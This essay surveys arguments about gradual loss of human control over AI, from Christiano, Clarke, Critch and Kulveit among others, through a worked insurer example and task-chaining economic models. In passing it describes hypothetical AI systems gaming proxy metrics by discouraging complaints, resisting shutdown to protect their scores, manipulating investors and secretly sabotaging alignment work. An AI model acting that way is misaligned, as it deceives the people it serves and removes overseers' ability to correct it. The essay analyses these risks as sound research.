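# Automating roles, teams or whole organizations, and when it becomes too late to correct course

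## Slow failure and the point of no return

In a slow failure, companies, governments and individuals hand more and more decisions to AI systems over years. Each step looks sensible to the people who take it, but together the steps leave people unable to change direction. Many accounts of AI catastrophe instead describe a sudden event, in which a very capable system escapes its makers' control and seizes power before anyone can respond. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of what AI safety researchers should work on, includes both kinds of failure in its definition of loss of control, since AI systems may actively undermine the measures meant to contain them or people may passively cede control.

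In a slow failure, it can become too late to correct course long before the harm occurs. When that happens may also depend on whether machines take over a single job, a whole team's work, or the running of an entire organization in one step. No study has measured this relationship directly. Arguments about it rely largely on ideas from a few essays that AI researchers posted online in 2019 and 2020.

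### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the best-known version of this argument about slow failure in 2019, as the first part of *What failure looks like*. He starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it searches enormous numbers of strategies for ones that score well, which only helps when there is a score.

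People will give AI systems measurable proxy goals in place of the things they want but can't measure. These proxies will work for a time and then diverge from what people wanted. Companies that maximize profit will end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces will reduce complaints by suppressing them and by hiding their own failures. Investors will own shares in increasingly profitable firms and try to use the money to affect the world, but their advisers will only manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect.

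Something like this happens without AI. Many US police departments use CompStat, a system for tracking crime figures that also influences officers' pay and promotion. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Sam Clarke, 2020) takes these figures from a podcast, so they are rough.

For a while people can keep up by spotting bad proxies, improving them, and forbidding the worst abuses. Christiano expects this work to become too complex for unaided human reasoning, and people will then hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. He doubts there will be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. "People really will be getting richer for a while", he writes, and well-informed people will disagree in good faith about whether the situation is bad,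 much as they now disagree about corporate lobbying. Popular movements may push for reform without a clear target. A state that slows down will fall behind the others economically and militarily.

The second part of Christiano's essay describes a scenario in which AI systems seek influence for its own sake, and which ends in a sudden breakdown. He thinks the slow failure can turn into this scenario.

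He was assuming that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its users mean. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a later and longer version of the argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, drops this assumption. It argues that societies look after people partly because they need people's work and cooperation, and that this pressure fades once machines outcompete people in nearly every role. Aligning each system with its designer's intentions would then not be enough. Both versions need AI to keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual accounts, says they add realism but all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled for a decade, people would have time to catch up with the repairs, and the argument would look much weaker.

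### Why people might fail to reverse it

Christiano said little about why people who can see the trouble coming would not stop it, and Clarke took up that question. A bad situation becomes a catastrophe rather than a setback only through lock-in, when no sacrifice people are able to make will reverse it. Clarke described five mechanisms, of which the first three delay a response and the last two could make the delay permanent.

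Short-term incentives slow correction. A firm or government that refuses to use AI loses customers or votes to those that use it, so each goes ahead even where all of them would prefer restraint. Regulatory capture adds to the delay, because people who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them. The evidence is also ambiguous. The systems improve the numbers people use to judge how things are going, so defenders can point to hard evidence, while critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong.

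Clarke's best illustration is the British colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. Each tribe had good reason to sell land for guns and metal tools, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. But the sales weakened the Māori as a whole, and by 1848 the British had bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. For years it was also hard to say that the newcomers were a threat. Trade made the Māori richer, most early contact was peaceful, and some 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British were strong enough to do without Māori goodwill, they broke agreements, confiscated land and went to war.

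That last phase is Clarke's fifth mechanism, opposition to taking back influence. An AI system that pursues a proxy will score worse if people switch it off, which gives it a reason to resist. How far it would go depends on how general it is. A narrow police system that minimizes complaints before the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't file any. A long campaign to change public opinion wouldn't help it meet that goal, but might help a more general system.

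The remaining mechanism, dependency and deskilling, can prevent people from reversing course even if the machines do not resist. Clarke asks what would happen if research showed that electricity will make the distant future worse. Some people would look for ways to modify the grid and others would attack the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity, because that would throw society into chaos. With AI, people could also lose the skills they need to go back. If machines do most of the work of doctors and lawyers, societies will close most of their medical and law schools, and too few trained people will be left to take over the work.

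Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that dependency and opposition are the main reasons he expects lock-in, and that the first three matter less. He seems right about what would make lock-in permanent, though the first three determine how much time people waste before they try to correct course.

The historical evidence for all this is thin, and Clarke calls it "far from decisive". He looked for precedents that fit his mechanisms (the others are climate change and the adoption of farming) and left for future work the search for cases where the mechanisms failed to operate. Fitting cases can show that lock-in is possible, but we can learn very little from them about how often societies get into this kind of trouble and then get out again.

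### How likely researchers have thought it

Only one survey, now several years old, has asked researchers to estimate the probability of Christiano's slow story. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett approached 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 responded. Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe (roughly, extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios explained it. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five named scenarios, including slow failure, and 20% for "other scenarios".

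Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person answered 70% or more, and the median self-rated confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The wording also lowered the figure for slow failure, because it excluded cases in which one of the two AI takeover scenarios on the list also happened. A researcher who expected a slow decline followed by a sudden collapse would have put that probability elsewhere.

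Newer surveys address the subject indirectly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from mid-2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progresses rapidly. The survey defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, but in Christiano's scenario people could lose the ability to change course without such a catastrophe.

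*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over the five years to 2030. Competitive dynamics, meaning races that push developers and states to deploy unsafe systems, ranked among the most severe, with an estimated 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm if nobody adds new safeguards. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked only twentieth by severity, but eighth when the experts named the risks that worried them most. The difference may be partly due to the severity thresholds, which Saeri and colleagues concede are easier to picture for an attack than for a gradual social shift.

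The experts canvassed for Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* came closest to Christiano in substance. They described a drift after which people find it harder to "question, contest or even notice what has changed". The university's summary gives no probability for this drift.

### Too late for whom, and with what means

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave the point of no return its usual definition, the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. Someone choosing a career that takes ten years to produce results needs to know when that day will come, and it may be years before AI systems hold any political power. In one of his examples, which is close to Christiano's story, fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money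 that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or to keep them out of positions of power.

A commenter objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. For example, when it becomes too late to stop a 1 kg ball, falling from rest, from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. The ball gains 9.8 kilogram-metres per second of momentum every second, so a net that can hold up to 49 can stop it until five seconds into its fall, and a net that can hold 98 can stop it until ten. Because the point of no return depends on the net's strength, it would make no sense to use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

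Kokotajlo agreed. He replied that "we" in his post meant a particular group with some present influence, and that he measured the loss from what that group has today. However much influence the group lost in the past, it reaches the point of no return when most of the remainder is gone. The commenter still doubted that influence in the real world is simple enough to run out at any identifiable moment, and Kokotajlo had allowed in his post for a gradual loss that might already have begun. The two agreed on the logic but differed over whether a single date is a useful simplification. It probably isn't for humanity as a whole, but the date can be quite definite for one group with one tool, as with the net.

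Any such date must therefore specify whom it applies to and what means they have of correcting course. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach much the same view from control theory in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it is always relative to who is in control and at what level. One group can lose control while another keeps it, and a group can lose control over small things without losing it over large ones.

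Nobody has yet found the thresholds for society at large. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still lists them as a research priority and warns that people may give up authority before anyone detects the decline.

### One job, one department, one company

An insurer's claims department gives these questions a manageable size. The insurer could automate it at three levels.

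In role-level automation, an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without approval of each one) takes over one person's job. For example, an agent replacing an insurance claims handler reads the file, requests photographs, estimates the damage and proposes a payment. Human handlers still do the same work, so the supervisor can compare the agent with them and, if it does badly, give them its files within a week.

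In team-level automation, a group of agents runs the whole claims department, from the first phone call through the fraud check to the payment and any complaint. Managers see claims going in, money going out, and a few summary figures such as the average time to settle.

In organization-level automation, AI systems also make the management decisions. They set prices, choose which risks to insure, decide how much money to hold in reserve, and pick the figures the company uses to judge its claims handling. The directors and shareholders may keep all their legal rights, as Christiano's investors do.

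The levels describe how much is automated in one step, so an insurer that replaces forty handlers one at a time can end up with a department that has no people in it without ever making a team-level decision. Replacing them gradually keeps experienced people in the department for most of the process and gives the insurer forty chances to stop, but no single replacement looks big enough to argue about. In the discussion under Clarke's essay, Shah said he expects that the chance to prevent failure will fall while AI systems are still replacing individual workers, and that by the time they replace whole institutions it is probably far too late.

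The point of no return also depends on who is trying to correct course. A claims manager can bring people back only while the company still has a budget for them and someone to train them. Customers can switch to another insurer, but this stops helping once every insurer has automated in the same way. A regulator that can order human review may be able to correct course for longer than either, provided it employs people who can still read a claims file.

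### Noticing, deciding, acting

Effective oversight requires people to notice a problem, decide to respond, and act in time to make a difference. Chin and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence as a control loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. Each part can fail while the other two still work.

Suppose the insurer's agents have a target of fewer complaints and have learned to word refusals so that claimants give up. Complaints fall, so the summary figures look excellent, and somebody would have to read a sample of files or talk to claimants to notice the fault. In a human department, staff might tell an outsider, as officers did when they told interviewers what was happening to the CompStat numbers, but a department of agents has no staff to do so.

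Noticing the problem is of little use if the board can't agree on what to do. Generous settlements cost money, rival insurers are using similar agents, and the evidence of harm is a few sad letters, while a chart shows results improving. Clarke's first three mechanisms all cause harm at this stage.

Correcting course requires people who can handle claims, and dependency and deskilling determine whether the insurer still has any. The recovery time is the time between deciding to reverse an automation and having people who can do the work again. The longer it is, the earlier the point of no return comes. If the insurer will be beyond saving in three years, the board needs six months to agree, and hiring and training a new department takes another year, then somebody has to notice the problem within the next eighteen months. If the old handlers still work there and recovery takes only a month,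 somebody has to notice it within twenty-nine months.

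## The argument over replacing workers or replacing institutions

Shah's remark about replacing whole institutions came out of a side issue. Clarke had written in September 2020 that most human institutions are at least somewhat interpretable, meaning outsiders can work out why they act as they do. Outsiders therefore tend to catch people who tamper with the figures, as they eventually did with CompStat. Machine learning systems are hard to interpret, so Clarke expected their tampering to be harder to catch.

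Shah questioned this in the comments. He wrote that machine learning systems are far more interpretable than humans, so replacing people one for one shouldn't make much difference, but that a single system replacing an entire institution would probably be harder to understand than the institution. He guessed that Christiano's slow story was closer to replacing individual people.

A commenter, Ofer, objected that replacing even one person can make decisions much harder to understand. It is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because we can question the editor or other editors. (We can also ask today's language models why they chose an article, though their answer may not be the real reason.) Ofer also expected one-for-one replacement to become uncompetitive eventually. Even before then, AI systems in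 different institutions might affect each other in ways nobody can follow, for example if one advises a chief executive and another the regulator.

Shah replied that he had never claimed one-for-one replacement would stay competitive. He expected AI systems to be filling human jobs at the last point when people could still prevent the failure. By the time they replace institutions, he said, "we probably are far beyond the position where we could do anything". He also thought hidden dealings between the two advisers unlikely, because developers will probably train AI systems to communicate in ordinary language and behave in vaguely human ways. Ofer doubted that such systems could compete with ones built purely to raise profit or the time users spend, in work like choosing posts for a feed or setting prices at Walmart.

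Clarke then conceded that he had been picturing AI systems replacing entire institutions, and that Christiano's story felt closer to replacing people. But he was unsure that institutions would stay interpretable even then, because the best way to "carve up" an institution may differ for humans and AI systems. Human organizations are built around learning, so people start at the bottom, pick up skills, and earn the trust to act alone. An organization of AI systems wouldn't need that progression, since the "CEO" could copy its model parameters to the "intern". If a stranger structure works better, competition will push firms toward it, and outsiders may find it much harder to understand.

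Shah agreed with nearly all of this. He expected something more like a stock of AI "graduates" in particular subjects, which firms copy as needed, but he didn't think this difference affected Clarke's point. He also gave a reason to expect about as much interpretability as we have now. In the scenario they were discussing, AI systems are roughly as capable as people, so organizing a society still takes a lot of modularity, meaning separate parts with limited jobs that pass work to one another. If each AI system is about as opaque as a person, and we know nothing else, the whole should be about as understandable as current society. He called this "not a particularly strong argument", given how little anyone knows about the future.

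He was right to rate it low. People divide up work partly because of limits that have little to do with how capable they are. A claims handler can read only so many files in a day and can't copy what she knows into a colleague's head. Equally capable AI systems without those limits could manage with fewer divisions. Some divisions would probably survive, since an insurer may still want one agent to propose payments and another to approve them, so that a single error doesn't go unchecked.

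The exchange did not settle whether replacing institutions would itself do damage. Shah's ordering of the two events is consistent both with the view that automating larger units makes the loss of control happen sooner and with the view that it only shows control has already been lost. Other writers have given reasons to think that the size of the unit makes no difference, because competition leads to the same end, or that automating small units is more dangerous, because nobody notices a threshold being crossed.

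### Larger units as a cause

Ofer and Clarke make most of the case for a causal effect. In a department of people, workers pass work to each other as forms, emails and questions, and a supervisor or auditor can look at it at each handover. A system designed from scratch might have no such handovers. In the insurer's claims department, the fraud check might become one of thousands of considerations in a single judgment about what to pay, leaving no separate check for a regulator to inspect.

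To tell whether the size of the step matters, we have to compare insurers that end up equally automated. Suppose one insurer replaces its forty handlers one at a time and another replaces the whole department in a weekend. Both keep their handovers if they end up with forty agents passing forms to one another, and both lose them if they later merge the agents to save money, as Clarke thought competition might make them do. The harm comes from the design of the finished department. A large step makes the opaque, merged design more likely, because the second insurer is designing from scratch anyway, but small steps can also lead to it.

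A causal account also has to explain why people couldn't recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end human civilization, counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. Replacing a department in one step could remove those means quickly, since forty people who leave in the same month take their knowledge with them. But the insurer knows when it is taking this risk, so it can keep ten handlers on for a year, run the old and new departments side by side, and agree beforehand on what would make it turn back. An insurer that replaces its handlers one at a time has no obvious point at which to make such plans.

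A large step could make recovery slower or faster, depending on how the board responds to the warning. The causal answer looks strongest when a board redesigns the work and dismisses the staff at the same time, keeping nobody in reserve. A board automating to cut costs will be tempted to do both at once.

### Larger units as a sign that it has already happened

Shah's own words fit this reading best. As AI systems become more capable, people rely on them for more, and firms can hand over larger units. Reliance and unit size would then grow together without either causing the other. By the time the insurer's directors let AI set prices and reserves, AI may have spent years writing the reports they would use to judge those prices, and the last actuary who could have redone the calculations may have retired, so the formal handover would change very little.

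*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar sequence in government. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as a bottleneck, so they delegate more. This delegation weakens people's own capacity to decide until they can't contest the results, and the arrangement becomes irreversible, even though people keep their votes and formal authority throughout. Any of these steps might not follow from the last. For example, a court can overturn a decision that its judges could not have produced as quickly, so people who can no longer do the work can sometimes still contest it.

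Whether organization-level automation causes the loss of control or is only a sign of it matters a great deal for policy. Suppose a government forbids AI systems to make management decisions. If the automation is a cause, the ban delays the loss of control. If it is only a sign, the ban comes too late to help and may make things worse by hiding the sign, because directors would go on approving decisions they can no longer judge.

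Shah's ordering applies to society as a whole and can't be inferred from any single firm, because firms automate at very different speeds. An online shop with one product could hand everything to AI systems while hospitals, banks and ministries still run on people, and society could easily get back whatever it had lost. To use organization-level automation as a sign, one would have to know how many institutions had been automated and how much everyone else depended on them.

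### Competition leading to the same end

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made the best-known argument that it doesn't matter much exactly who gets replaced, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Critch thinks competition to produce more could work like this, and he tells one story several times with the details changed.

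In the management-first version, technology companies sell software that analyzes a firm's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including chief executives, and firms that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities increasingly trade with one another, until they form a network that can operate with no outside input, which Critch calls the production web. One of its companies develops software that does engineers' work only after this network has formed. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these firms.

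The engineering-first version swaps the two jobs. The original product writes code from plain instructions, so it replaces engineers first, and some companies use it to build software that negotiates deals. The software that decides what to build next and directs the coding software appears late in the story.

From there the two versions are the same. Regulators can't keep track of the firms, which no longer use human-run banks. Goods are so cheap that it is nearly impossible to make a legal case that anyone has been harmed. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are certain that something is wrong, the firms are too well defended and too necessary to stop, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live. In another version, the banks keep up by automating themselves and governments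 demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries have to relax theirs or become insignificant.

Stories by one author that share an ending can't show that the ending is likely. These stories also vary which occupation is automated first, but hardly vary the size of the unit being automated. Both main versions begin with tools that do individual jobs and end with automated companies. The stories also describe where automation leads, not when it becomes too late to correct course. In the management-first version, human engineers still maintain the software after it has started giving orders, and for a while they could presumably switch it off. In the engineering-first version, human managers still decide what to build, but fewer and fewer people can check how the software builds it. The two versions could easily leave people different amounts of time to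 correct course, even if both end with the production web.

One reader who admired the essay objected to its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation. Critch's conclusion holds only if competition is strong enough to overcome both.

Christiano raised a more basic objection in the comments, asking why any company would aim at maximum production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. Such a firm would automate fully, produce as efficiently as its rivals, and give its shareholders the proceeds. If the economy were heading for disaster, its automated chief executive could warn the board. Christiano also thought that looking after human interests cost so little that firms that did so would fall behind only very slowly.

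Critch answered that by this stage the board will have told the automated chief executive to stop checking in. At first the two meet regularly, and the board's corrections keep the system doing what the board wants. Then the board decides the meetings make the company slow and uncompetitive. The system may warn that it will serve the board less well without them, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none can arrange a deal. In Critch's view, alignment is a matter of degree, and each concession to competition reduces it a little.

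Christiano didn't accept that this system was aligned. He wrote that if it keeps the board happy from one decision to the next while drifting further from what the board really wants, it is a textbook case of misalignment. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, added that a few powerful governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell their leaders what was coming. Critch was less confident in governments. He put the chance of human extinction this century at 10% or more through such a race between two or more cultures, and at most about 3% through a takeover by a single system.

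Christiano and Critch disagree about less than they appear to. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), posted soon after Critch's essay, Christiano called the essay similar to his own story in many ways. The two differ mainly over whether to blame badly aligned systems or a failure to cooperate, and so over what researchers should work on.

Critch's reply also somewhat weakens the case that the unit being automated matters. He traces the loss of control to the moment when a board stops reviewing decisions, but reviews can lapse at any level. An individual engineer can stop reading what a coding assistant writes, for example. Colleagues may still catch the errors the engineer misses, whereas few people inside a company can catch errors its board no longer looks for. Competition may eventually push both the engineer and the board to stop reviewing, but not necessarily at the same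 time, and the two lapses may not be equally easy to repair.

### Small steps that nobody notices

The argument that automating small units is more dangerous rests on a claim about why institutions serve people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two kinds of influence people have over institutions. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence institutions because institutions can't function without them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so it has reason to keep them educated and reasonably content. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate the second kind of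 influence because we have never seen a society without it.

Their claim implies that even a small step can cross a dangerous threshold, though they don't compare small steps with large ones. Each person an institution replaces is one fewer who could refuse, complain or talk to a journalist. Suppose that a police force has 1,000 officers, that a fifth of them would refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd, and that the order fails if at least 100 refuse. The force can replace 500 officers with machines and the order will still fail. If it replaces one more, the order can succeed. Nobody would learn that the force had crossed the threshold until somebody gave the order.

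Calculations about individual replacements will tend to leave this out. In *economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that efficiency gains are easy to measure, while the loss of autonomy (roughly, the ability to survive and pursue your plans even when others turn against you) is not. Economists usually ask what is worth doing at the margin, but political power depends on what would happen in the worst case. His example is American manufacturing. Moving it abroad had clear economic benefits, and now even most US military supply chains depend on production in China. Similarly, an officer's ability to refuse an unlawful order has no value on an ordinary day, so it won't appear in any comparison between the officer's salary and the price of a machine.

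Ngo also stresses the value of conspicuous lines that people can agree to defend. He has property rights and taxes in mind, but the point applies well to automation. People could rally around a rule that no bank may be run by a machine. A rule that an insurer must keep at least seventeen of its forty claims handlers would be harder to defend, because people could ask why the number shouldn't be sixteen.

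The change may begin before anyone loses a job. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make unnecessary, which would lengthen the recovery time in advance. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, connects individual users to the same problem. If people working with AI produce results that don't reflect their own values, and these mixed teams still outcompete people working alone, then more and more important work will drift away from human values. This drift would not appear in a count of replaced workers, because people would still hold the jobs.

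All this also assumes that people respond to the size of each step and lose track of the total. Petr Jedlička disputes a similar assumption in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that accounts of gradual change include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would restrain the change, such as organized opposition and open conflict. They show a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", although people interpret what is happening to them and often act before it is complete. Someone who sees a neighbor's job disappear may well start to oppose automation long before losing their own.

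Small steps also make mistakes easier to undo. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* describes how the mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a method for solving optimization problems in the late 1940s, used it to plan his own diet. The computer's first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up. His case was unusually easy, because the errors were obvious and he could go back to ordinary meals the same evening. In a slow failure, the results look good and the old way of doing things may be gone.

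Clarke saw risks in both fast and slow change. If change is too fast, the first warning may already be fatal, and if it is too slow, warnings may never appear or people may ignore them. He was very unsure which was worse but leaned toward fast change, because institutions respond slowly even when alarmed. Larger steps are probably also worse than smaller ones, which are dangerous mainly where nobody is tracking their combined effect.

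### Whether people would let it get that far

By contrast, Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, suggests leaving much of the work until later because the loss would be gradual. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, he argues that people would have time to study the problem as it happens, with help from powerful AI. If AI systems or a small group of people seize power, it may be too late to respond once the danger is clear.

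Davidson's main objection is that the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. People may stop earning wages, but some will still own the machines, and well-aligned AI could invest on their behalf. He doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose control if truthful AI advisers warned them beforehand. He grants that everyone could lose power even with well-aligned AI, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because society would set millions of AI systems to work on the problem. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each advance would help with the next. Otherwise they would make little progress, because they were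 secretly sabotaging the work or had no motive to help.

Kulveit replied that ownership and taxes only protect people while the state enforces them, so people would depend on a state that needs them less than before. A co-author added that people who lose their savings can survive if they can still work, but pensioners who lose their pensions may not. Kulveit also rejected the idea that a few dozen people would be in charge. He thinks AI systems inside an institution will serve the institution, and the person at the top may become a figurehead. The British government, for example, collects taxes in the King's name, but he has no real say in how it sets or spends them.

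Another commenter pointed out that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later kings gave up what remained partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. This is a fair correction, and it weakens the example as evidence that power can be lost without anybody noticing, though the example still shows that a title can long outlast the power that came with it.

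Another co-author doubted that elites would cooperate even if they understood the danger. A leader might accept a deal that keeps him rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets his AI do as it pleases. Others would have to take similar deals to keep up. Elites who did cooperate would still argue over how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

Davidson made the best case he could for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, there are about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Using somewhat misaligned AI brings large competitive advantages, so people adopt beliefs that justify using it. They come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and companies stop offering ones that don't. The hundreds of people who could coordinate distrust each other and face no immediate threat to their own lives. Davidson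 still thought change on this scale was unlikely.

His advice to respond as problems appear assumes that someone will still be able to respond. That seems reasonable for a government with many capable officials, but much less so for the insurer, which could lose its last experienced handler before it had any reason to worry. Waiting is safest where people maintain the ability to do the work themselves.

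### What would favor each answer

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence, including the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Those figures could rise under any of the four answers. To choose between them, someone would also have to measure control directly, for example by planting errors in an organization's work and timing how long people take to find and correct them, or by asking staff to run a department without AI for a week.

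If automating larger units causes an earlier loss of the ability to correct course, organizations that automated whole departments in one step should do worse on such tests than those that automated the same share of the same work one job at a time. The comparison would have to hold the AI systems' abilities fixed, since firms probably hand over larger units when they have better systems. It would also have to account for how carefully firms are run, because a reckless board may both automate a whole department at once and neglect safeguards, which would make large steps look more harmful than they are.

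If automating larger units is only a sign of lost control, not a cause, the test results should collapse while people still hold the management jobs, and automating those jobs later should make little further difference. A rule that kept human managers in place would then fail to keep people in control. If firms under such a rule found and fixed errors much faster than other firms, that would be strong evidence against this answer.

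If it makes no difference whether firms automate roles, teams or whole organizations, rival firms in the same industry should lose control at about the same time, whichever jobs they automated first. The strength of competition should predict the date much better than how much they automate at each step, so a public agency or a protected monopoly should be able to reverse course for longer than a retailer with thin margins. Finding that all of them ended up equally automated wouldn't be enough to show this, because they could have passed the point of no return years apart.

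If automating in small steps is more dangerous, we should find that organizations that automated job by job lost the ability to reverse course without anyone deciding to give it up. Their meeting minutes would record many separate savings but no discussion of what would happen if the agents had to stop. We should also find that proposals to automate a whole department at once more often led someone to ask for a trial period, a reserve of trained staff or a regulator's opinion, and that those precautions were still in place when something went wrong.

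## Models of competition and recovery time

Economic models can't predict how firms would do on such tests, but economists have used them to work out which tasks a firm would automate together if it cared only about cost and quality. The firm would often automate several tasks as a group, sometimes including ones that people still do better.

### Steps that depend on each other

Many economists who study automation treat a job as a list of separate tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each one more cheaply. In Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, the tasks depend on one another. Output is the product of the quality of every step, Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the chance that a step goes right, so if any q is zero, output is zero.

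Suppose an insurance claim passes through ten steps and each goes right 95% of the time. About 60% of claims then come out right. Raising one step to 99% increases the number of correct claims by about 4%, and raising all ten increases it by about 51%. Each successive improvement adds more to the share of claims that come out right, from 2.5 percentage points for the first to 3.7 for the tenth.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to AI. In the model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she can do the others more carefully. Whether automating one task is profitable therefore depends on which others the firm automates, and the firm may do best to adopt several machines at once even if the machines improve smoothly. *Workflows and Automation* gets a similar result from learning. People get better at a task by doing related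 ones, so when the first few tasks in a cluster are automated, workers keep doing some of them for practice. Automating those first tasks therefore adds little output, and automating the rest of the cluster adds more.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where the boundaries fall. A person has to check the result when AI does a single step, but if AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. Adding a neighboring step to the chain therefore saves a check or some manual work, and the only downside is a lower chance that the whole chain succeeds.

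Their main example has three steps:

- The first takes a person 25 units of time. Checking AI's attempt takes just as long, although AI gets it right 95% of the time.
- The second takes a person 6 units, and AI gets it right only 30% of the time.
- The third takes a person 8 units and a checker 4, and AI gets it right 90% of the time.

A firm that decides about each step separately will give the first two to a person and the third to AI, at a cost of 35.4. If it gives all three to AI, the chain succeeds about one time in four, so someone has to check about four attempts on average, but the total cost falls to 15.6. AI takes over a step it usually gets wrong because nobody has to check that step separately.

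This works only if the final check catches every earlier error. The claims manager may not be able to tell from a fluent settlement letter that the AI misjudged the damage two steps earlier. In the example, a checker who accepted every first attempt would lower the recorded cost from 15.6 to 4, making the chain look even more worthwhile. Demirer and colleagues also assume that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking a short one, though they note that a little extra time per step wouldn't change the logic.

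The order of steps also affects whether a firm automates them. In another of their examples, a firm has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm hands over the two steps AI does fairly well if they are adjacent, but uses no AI if they alternate with the other two. Automating a longer chain of steps becomes worthwhile only above some level of reliability, so AI can improve for a while with little effect before firms automate a whole stretch of work at once.

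Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in records of which tasks people give to Anthropic's AI, Claude. Steps done by AI were next to one another far more often than chance would predict, and similar steps were more likely to be done by AI when the neighboring steps were too. This fits the model, but the same pattern would appear if AI were better suited to every step of some kinds of work. Also, a language model supplied the order of the tasks for part of the data.

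If this is right, role-level automation may not last long as a separate stage, because the cheapest unit to automate is a run of neighboring steps. Those steps may be part of one person's job or span several people's jobs.

### Who handles the exceptions

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models management as a system in which workers attempt problems and pass the ones they can't solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time. If workers can solve a share z of problems alone, one solver can support 1 / (h × (1 − z)) workers.

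Suppose each request takes a tenth of the solver's time and human workers solve 80% of problems alone. One solver can then support 50 workers. If AI agents that solve 95% alone replace the workers, she can support 200 agents. She still answers ten requests, but the share of the firm's problems she sees falls from a fifth to a twentieth.

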